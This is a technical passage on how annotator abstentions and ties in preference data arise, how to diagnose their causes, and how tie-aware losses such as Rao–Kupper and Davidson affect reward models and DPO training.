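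The annotators should be new because those from the first round have formed habits and may have learned what the team wants by talking to it. Teams usually reuse the same annotators instead. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts annotate again after each revision, and reports that two rounds are usually enough. This is sensible for writing guidelines, but it doesn't test them well because the experts may understand each other even if the text is still unclear to anyone who joins later.

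### What revisions have achieved

No published study appears to have run this test on abstentions in preference data. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues has the closest design, but its annotators had to choose "hateful" or "non-hateful", so it measured only how much they agreed.

Most of the reported improvements come from projects without a comparison group. For *CEHA* (2024), a dataset of conflict events in the Horn of Africa, annotators judged whether events were relevant. After a first trial with low agreement, the team clarified difficult cases, added examples and held feedback sessions. Kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.63, but the second trial used a new batch of only 20 examples, and the team calculated the 0.63 without an annotator it had removed for disagreeing with the others. In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators classified three sets of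 50 documents. They discussed their disagreements after each set, and the team revised the guidelines. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88, but the annotators had also gained practice, and each set contained different documents.

The *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a large rise in agreement when annotators rescored the same texts. Annotators scored how subjective each text was, and their first scores for a subset of 250 texts were only weakly correlated (0.09 to 0.24). When two annotators scored the subset again, their scores had a correlation of 0.68. The subset included texts on which annotators had first differed by more than 50 points, and the scores for those texts changed most. Extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt whatever the instructions, so attributing such a rise to a particular cause requires a control group.

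The experiment in Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023) is more informative because it compared two remedies on the same items. Crowdworkers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments. Each worker marked a range of acceptable ratings, similar to a response set, instead of a single score. A wide range shows that a worker is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places show that workers are sure but disagree.

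One group of new workers got more context, either a sentence using each word or the post that a comment replied to. Another group got five or six extra guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements. Each task had 25 workers per condition, and nobody could take part in two conditions of the same task.

| Items | Remedy | Result for word pairs | Result for comments |
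|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth with the widest ranges | Context | Ranges 21.4% narrower | Ranges 25.7% narrower |
| The tenth with the most disagreement | New guidelines | Disagreement 22.2% lower | Disagreement 11.2% lower |

A tenth of 50 items is only five, and Chen and Zhang chose them for their extreme scores, so chance probably explains some of each fall. No group rated the items again under the original conditions to show how much. But chance would have lowered the scores under both remedies, and only the matching remedy produced a statistically significant fall. The experiment therefore supports the idea that doubt about an item and disagreement about a criterion respond to different remedies.

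The new guidelines also widened the workers' ranges for the most disputed word pairs. Chen and Zhang suggest that the guidelines made people consider meanings and connections they had overlooked. In preference annotation, too, a better criterion could raise the abstention rate by alerting annotators to a problem they used to miss, and a team that judged the revision by abstentions alone would then reject it.

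The new guidelines had no significant effect on either kind of uncertainty when applied to all 50 items. Some were narrow or left a lot to interpretation, such as the rule that words in "a natural progression" are more similar. Another rule was that opposites such as light and dark are similar. This may increase agreement, but a search engine that treated opposites as near-synonyms would frustrate its users.

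### Cheaper tests

A team that can't run the full experiment can have annotators judge the same pairs on narrower criteria. If they abstain on "more helpful" but readily decide which response is more accurate and which is clearer, the problem is probably how "helpful" combines accuracy and clarity. If they also abstain on the narrower questions, the original criterion is less likely to be the cause.

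Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, changed the format instead. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 items, each with two responses to the same conversation. The annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the two directly, choosing "no preference" in 20% of comparisons. Two people judged each item, and the researchers called it ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart.

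About 10% of cases were ambiguous in the separate scores and 13% in the comparisons, but the two sets contained mostly different cases. Their overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, and the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format and that difficulty depends more on task design than on the items.

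The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because two annotators are too few to measure how ambiguous an item is. Even if the format had made no difference, a second round with the same form would have flagged a partly different set, and the researchers had no such round for comparison. They had also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so people could apply different standards on different days. Still, the low overlap is a good reason not to label an item ambiguous after using only one form.

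Adding context tests whether the item is incomplete. If annotators stop abstaining once they can open the attachment or read the earlier conversation, the missing context caused the abstentions, not the criterion or the annotators. Having experts rate the item tests whether the annotators lacked expertise. If two pharmacists pick the same answer to the ibuprofen question without hesitating, the pair was difficult for ordinary annotators but not ambiguous. If the pharmacists ask which dose the patient takes, the prompt lacks information that any annotator would need.

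Annotators' reasons for abstaining are the easiest evidence to collect. Harvey and colleagues suggest adding an option for items that cannot be annotated, to separate faults in the data from faults in the instructions.

A team can also ask annotators which part of the guidelines they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) criticises standard annotation for not recording this, because the team then can't tell whether an error comes from an unclear guideline or from an annotator who misread a clear one. In preference data, two annotators might choose opposite responses, one citing the clause on following instructions and the other the clause on avoiding harm. Their citations would reveal a conflict between clauses that the labels alone would not show.

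Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argued in *Revolt* that incomplete guidelines lead honest workers to interpret a concept differently, and that screening out "bad" workers doesn't solve this problem and may punish honest ones. In their system, workers labelled items, justified their labels where they disagreed with others, and then reviewed each other's explanations. According to Pradhan and colleagues, asking for justifications without the later steps did not make the labels more accurate. Explanations can help identify a problem, but someone still has to fix it.

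Interviews can reveal more than response buttons. A researcher can give eight or ten annotators the same three pairs, ask them to think aloud, and then ask what they took "helpful" to mean. That is too few people to estimate how common each interpretation is, but enough to discover that there are several. Interviews also reach annotators who never abstain, who may have the most serious misunderstanding.

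### Confident disagreement

The tests so far start from abstentions, so they can't find an unclear criterion that nobody notices. Ghafouri and colleagues describe how this happens with the word "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. They don't abstain because none of them sees a problem.

When the same question measures different things in different people, psychologists call it measurement non-invariance. Suppose a user writes that they have failed a driving test for the third time. Response A lists the most common reasons for failing, and response B offers comfort and encouragement. Of a hundred annotators, sixty take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A, while forty take it to mean supportive and choose B. The abstention rate is zero, even though the criterion is so unclear that the two groups are answering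 different questions.

Repeating the item doesn't reveal the problem either, because all hundred annotators would give the same answer again. Harvey and colleagues recommend repeating items to distinguish disagreement over unclear instructions from disagreement over values, but an annotator's private interpretation of the instructions can be as stable as a personal value.

The same caution applies to AI judges. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets as offensive or hateful. When a model labelled the same tweets again under identical conditions, the median kappa was 0.91. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers kept the definitions the same but changed the order of the questions, grouped the tweets in sixes or asked for a confidence score. The experiment did not test the wording of the criterion, but it shows that a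 model can label tweets consistently under one layout and still give different labels under another.

Besides interviews, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest statistical tests for items on which groups of annotators respond differently for reasons other than the quality being measured. A simpler check is whether the same annotators keep siding with each other, as they should if annotators understand "helpful" differently. A team could group annotators by their answers to half of the pairs and see whether the groups still disagree on the other half. If the items are ambiguous, which annotators agree with each other should vary more from pair to pair.

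Stable groups could also reflect different values. To check, the team can ask annotators separately which response is more informative and which is more supportive. If nearly everyone names A for the first quality and B for the second, they agree about the responses but disagree about what "helpful" means. The team can then define the word and ask again. Annotators who switch had understood the question differently. Those who follow the definition but still believe that B serves the user better have a real difference of opinion, which guidelines can overrule but not remove. Ghafouri and colleagues would address a misunderstanding by fixing the question, and a real disagreement by adapting models to different users.

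Confident disagreement is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair of responses, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored both responses. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

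The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. The most frequent ones were these:

| What the disagreement was about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response was | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
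| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

The samples were small, so each share could easily be off by ten points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The categories are better evidence against mistakes than for individual preferences. In one pair from MultiPref, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Annotators may disagree because their tastes differ, or because the criterion gives no guidance on length. The taxonomy sorts pairs by what annotators disagreed about, so it can't show whether a clearer rule would have led them to agree. Only changing the guidelines could show that. Unclear prompts are the category closest to ambiguous items, and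 they played a part in only about a fifth of the cases.

### Abstention and disagreement together

Uncertainty and disagreement can each occur without the other, so a team should look at the abstention rate together with the level of disagreement among annotators who chose a winner.

| | Little disagreement | Much disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Few abstentions** | A clear item and criterion, or a misreading that everyone shares | Different readings of the criterion, or real differences in taste |
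| **Many abstentions** | Missing expertise, where those who know the answer agree; or similar responses, where those who choose share a habit such as picking the longer one | Ambiguous items, a criterion that people recognise as unclear, or equal quality with random guesses |

The table narrows down the possible causes but doesn't settle which one is right. A single ambiguity score like Klugmann and Kondermann's would merge three of its four cells. The cells are harder to tell apart in small samples. If three of five annotators abstain, for example, only two are left to agree or disagree.

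The next step depends on the levels of both abstention and disagreement. If many annotators abstain but few disagree, the team should bring in a specialist or check whether the responses are nearly identical. If many abstain and many disagree, the team should run the re-annotation test. If few abstain but many disagree, the team should ask annotators what they think the criterion means, because more answers under the same guidelines would only measure the split more precisely.

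Most pairs with few abstentions and little disagreement need no attention, but annotators sometimes agree because they have misread the criteria in the same way. Pradhan and colleagues found several kinds of image for which most of their nine workers chose an answer the researchers had defined as wrong. This happened in tasks with a less obvious purpose, such as counting wolves and foxes as dogs, even though the instructions included a few examples. A team can catch shared misreadings by labelling a small random sample of apparently easy pairs itself and comparing its labels with the annotators' choices.

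## How abstentions are used in training

The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner and a loser, so developers have to decide how to handle abstentions. They can leave abstentions out of training, count them as half a win for each response, or use a different model that gives ties their own probability. Each option assumes something about why the annotator abstained.

### Leaving abstentions out

Discarding abstentions is the simplest treatment and a common one. Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs with a fairly strong preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Qwen2, a Chinese family of language models, avoided close pairs from the start. They had a reward model score several responses to each prompt and kept only the best and the worst.

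Discarding abstentions wastes answers that someone paid for and changes the mix of easy and hard pairs. For example, if a project has one annotator per pair, and annotators abstain on 5% of 500 easy pairs and 45% of 500 hard ones, discarding leaves 475 easy pairs and 275 hard ones. The share of hard pairs falls from 50% to 37%. A reward model that picks the better response in 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones would score 75% on the original mix, but 79% on test data filtered the same way.

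If the project had recorded which pairs were hard, it could try to restore the balance by giving each remaining hard pair a weight of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. This would be valid if the answers were missing at random, meaning that the chance of a missing answer depends only on recorded information. The 275 hard pairs with an answer would then resemble the 225 without one. They probably don't, because annotators tend to abstain when their preference is weak, and the records don't include the strength of that preference. If two hard pairs have the same subject and length, the one that got an answer is more likely to have a visible difference between its responses. Such data are not missing at random, so weighting by subject or length can't fully correct them.

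If most annotators abstain on questions about drug doses because they lack the expertise, the reward model learns about drug doses from the few who felt confident, whether or not their confidence was justified.

### Half a win for each response

When a tie counts as half a win for each side, as it did for Christiano and colleagues, the loss is the average of the penalty for "A wins" and the penalty for "B wins". With d for the score gap r(A) − r(B),

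loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction, so training pulls them together.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this idea to graded answers. Each answer becomes a number z, which is 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins, 0.5 for a tie and something in between for a slight preference. The loss is then

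loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

Their theory requires that the average z for a pair equal the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, 60% of the answers could be "A is better" (z = 1) and 40% "the same" (z = 0.5), since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. To give the middle grades a definite value, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This makes the numbers easier to use, but annotators then have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

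To test the method, the researchers generated labels, including ties, from the scores of a large existing reward model, so no person declared a tie. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels. One, based on a Llama model, chose the better response in 76.7% of pairs on an outside test when trained only on wins and losses. Adding ties raised this to 80.2%, and using five grades raised it to 81.0%.

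A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set fixed at 32,768 pairs. As the share rose from zero to 75%, accuracy on the outside test showed no clear trend, staying between 75% and 78% for the Llama model and between 82% and 85% for another small model. Replacing three quarters of the winners with ties therefore did little harm, but the experiment doesn't show how well the remaining 8,192 clear pairs would have done alone. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50% for both models. Giving every response the same score minimizes the loss on such data, which contain no information about which responses are good.

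Ties did make the reward models less overconfident. The team compared the small models' predictions with the large model's probabilities, using a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Llama model's penalty fell from 1.04 without ties to 0.33 when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

### Giving ties their own probability

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. They reasoned that judges cannot perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. The indecision model from psychophysics has the same structure.

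The Rao–Kupper model is easiest to write with strengths instead of scores. The strength of a response is s = e^r, so a score gap of 1.39 means that one response is four times as strong as the other. The probabilities are

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + θs(B))

P(B wins) = s(B) / (s(B) + θs(A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The threshold parameter θ is at least 1, and higher values make ties more common. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

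If θ = 2 and both responses have strength 1, each wins with probability 1/(1 + 2), which leaves a one-third chance of a tie. If A's strength rises to 4, A wins with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, and B wins with probability 1/(1 + 8), or 11%. The chance of a tie falls to 22%, as it should when one response is stronger.

In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed an alternative. In the example just given, A is four times as strong as B but wins six times as often. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to match the ratio of strengths, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

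P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + 2ν√(s(A)s(B)))

P(tie) = 2ν√(s(A)s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B) + 2ν√(s(A)s(B)))

Here ν controls how common ties are. With ν = 0.5, equally strong responses again tie a third of the time. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, A gets 57% of the answers, B gets 14%, and 29% are ties.

The choice between the two models affects how much harm the simpler treatments do. Suppose a developer fits the basic Bradley–Terry model to so many answers on the 4-to-1 pair that the shares are exact.

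| How annotators behave | True score gap | Estimate if ties are left out | Estimate if ties count as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| As in Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.92 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each response makes the estimated gap between the two responses too small under both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. Leaving ties out makes the estimate too large under Rao–Kupper and correct under Davidson, but even when the estimate is correct, the training data contain fewer close pairs than they should.

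Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that under the Rao–Kupper model, the score gap shrinks whenever annotators who would have called a tie must choose and split their choices evenly. This happens because, on average, such choices have the same effect as counting each tie as half a win for each response. The gap shrinks by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), or 0.22 for θ = 2.

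Liu, Ge and Zhu also derived a correction that enlarges the gaps estimated from old forced-choice datasets to their proper size. It assumes that annotators who couldn't decide were equally likely to pick either response. If they tended to pick the longer one, the correction would magnify that bias along with the real differences. The team also tested a loss that models ties directly, using openly available language models to add ties to an existing dataset. Models trained with this loss did better than models trained with Bradley–Terry. The team names the shortage of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of the work.

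### Why "cannot judge" is not a tie

Half-wins and both tie models treat an abstention as evidence that the two responses are close. This is correct when the annotator means that the responses are equally good or that the difference is too small to notice. But an annotator who chooses "I can't judge this" gives information only about their own knowledge.

Suppose one answer to the ibuprofen question is four times as strong as the other. Annotators who understand the question answer as the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2 predicts, so 67% choose the better answer, 22% call a tie and 11% choose the worse one. But 60% of all annotators say they can't judge. If the form or the software merges these answers with the ties, the totals become 27%, 69% and 4%. With θ still at 2, the best-fitting score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.39, even though nobody's opinion of the answers changed. A higher θ would recover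 much of the gap for this pair, but the same θ applies to every other pair in the dataset.

Leaving out the "cannot judge" answers gives the correct gap of 1.39, but the estimate is less precise because it uses only 40% of the answers. If no annotator understood the question, there is no estimate.

### Experiments with direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each response by how much its probability has changed since the start of training, then puts the pair's two scores into the Bradley–Terry loss.

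Chen and colleagues tested how ties affect DPO in two translation tasks and one summarisation task. They constructed the ties instead of asking people for them. For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the team trained a model with DPO on an existing dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as the tie.

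Adding the tied pairs to standard DPO made results worse in all three tasks. The team then replaced Bradley–Terry with Rao–Kupper in one variant of DPO and with Davidson in another, and set both so that equally good responses would tie half the time. With the same tied pairs, these variants performed about as well as standard DPO trained only on clear pairs. They also changed the original model less. In the final version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Chen and colleagues also report that the variants did better than standard DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

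Standard DPO cannot represent a tie, so each tied pair still had a labeled winner. In translation, this was the version with the slightly higher score. The drop in performance is therefore evidence against forcing choices on close pairs, but it doesn't show how half-wins would perform. The 2024 results also suggest that discarding ties does little harm to output quality.

Models trained only on clear pairs tend to be poor at recognising close ones. Chen and colleagues used the trained translation models to sort new pairs into wins and ties with the Rao–Kupper formula. At the setting that worked best, standard DPO trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. It gave most ties a confident winner, as one would expect when close pairs are missing from the training data. The Rao–Kupper variant identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

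Some existing datasets contain ties that nobody marked. In UltraFeedback, which uses scores from OpenAI's GPT-4, two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois have nearly the same wording and the same score of 8.5, but a popular version of the dataset lists one as preferred. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, counted pairs with equal GPT-4 scores as ties and built training sets of 20,000 pairs with up to 30% ties. Their version of DPO, also based on Rao–Kupper, predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one. It was also more accurate on datasets without ties, so modelling ties explains only part of the advantage. The new loss also requires the winner to lead by a margin, which may make training less sensitive to doubtful labels.

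*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports on training with labels from small AI judges that could decline to pick a winner. Used with a loss that models ties, these labels produced better-aligned models than forced choices from large language models or labels from human experts. The paper's explanation is that every judge has a resolution limit, the smallest difference in quality it can reliably detect, and forced answers below that limit are mostly noise. Because the small judges had both a tie option and a loss that used it, the result doesn't mean that small models judge better than experts. Experts with the same advantages might have done better still.

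The same paper divides ties into "both good" and "both bad". A loss based only on score gaps treats both kinds the same, even though a developer wants the model to give the answer in the Canberra pair and not the one in the Sydney pair.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs with a small margin can destabilise training with preference losses but still help in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a response without comparing it to another. Their method, MixDPO, is an alternative to discarding these pairs. When annotators declare a tie, imitation makes sense if both responses are good, but it would be a mistake for the Sydney pair.

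### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

In the experiments so far, ties were a by-product of annotation. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) adds ties deliberately, to stop a model from relying on spurious features. Such features, like length or a confident tone, go along with better responses in the training data but don't make a response better. The paper proves that, for a simplified kind of model, preference training generally gives spurious features some weight, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove that weight.

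Tie training aims to reduce a model's reliance on spurious features such as length. It takes pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in these features, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. The loss function stays the same. For example, a model might score the longer of two equally good responses 2 points higher. If the random label agrees, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap slightly. If the label disagrees, the loss is 2.13 and training narrows the gap with a push about seven times as strong. Over many such pairs, the gap shrinks. Since the responses don't differ in quality, the model can only close the gap by giving less weight to length.

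On average, a random label has the same effect as half a win for each response. It shrinks the difference in score that the model learns between them, which is a distortion when one response is better but useful when they differ only in ways unrelated to quality. An annotator who has to choose between two equally good responses and guesses at random supplies the same kind of data, while one who always picks the longer response teaches the model to favor length.

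The team tested the method with hotel recommendations. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined a hotel's value. Other details, such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect value but were correlated with it in the training data. The team created the ties by pairing hotels with nearly equal value but very different irrelevant details.

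| Irrelevant details in the test | Accuracy with clear preferences only | Accuracy with ties added |
|---|---|---|
| Go along with value, as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Much weaker link with value | 74% | 83% |
| Point to the worse hotel | 64% | 87% |

The ties were added to the clear preferences, but the extra data alone don't seem to explain the gains. When the ties were between hotels whose irrelevant details differed little, the same amount of data yielded only 77% in the hardest test. In a related experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on reversed correlations stayed near 25% however many clear preferences the team added, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

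Ties also differ in how much they help. If a model already gives both responses the same score, a random label has no effect on average, because either label would shift the scores by the same amount in opposite directions. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects the ties with the largest score gaps. In another hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties selected this way gave an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties selected at random. In a task where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

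In the hotel tasks, the researchers could calculate each hotel's value. For ordinary responses, somebody has to judge whether two are equally good, and neither paper establishes how to do this reliably on a large scale. Annotators who click "same quality" could supply candidates, but some of those ties would be mistakes. If a tired annotator calls two mortgage comparisons a tie and misses a serious error in one of them, tie training would teach the model to ignore that error. Choosing the ties with the largest score gaps could make this worse, because a large gap may reflect a real difference that the annotator overlooked. It would be sensible to have a second person check those pairs before training on them.

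### What to do for each cause

The right treatment depends on the cause of the abstention, which a team can look for with recorded reasons, expert ratings and re-annotation.

| Cause | Treatment | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, or a difference too small to notice | Model it as a tie | The two scores move closer, as they should |
| Ambiguous item | Model it as a tie if both responses are defensible; drop it if the prompt lacks essential information | The model learns no arbitrary winner |
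| Unclear criterion | Rewrite the guidelines and re-annotate | The pair stays out until annotators can apply the criterion |
| Missing expertise | Route it to an expert; drop it if there is none | The expert's answer replaces the abstention |
| Low effort | Drop the answer and ask another annotator | The pair stays in, with a usable answer |

Experts may also call a pair a tie, and that tie belongs in the training data because it describes the responses. After the guidelines change, the team should re-annotate every pair the new rule covers, including pairs that already have a winner, so that all the labels follow the same standard.

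Many datasets don't record why annotators abstained. In the worked examples, leaving out real ties raised the score gap from 1.39 to 1.79, while counting "cannot judge" as a tie lowered it to 0.39. With those numbers, leaving out unexplained abstentions is safer, but if nearly all of them are real ties, modelling them as ties is better. A team can roughly estimate the proportions by showing a hundred of the abstained pairs to new annotators and asking those who abstain for a reason.
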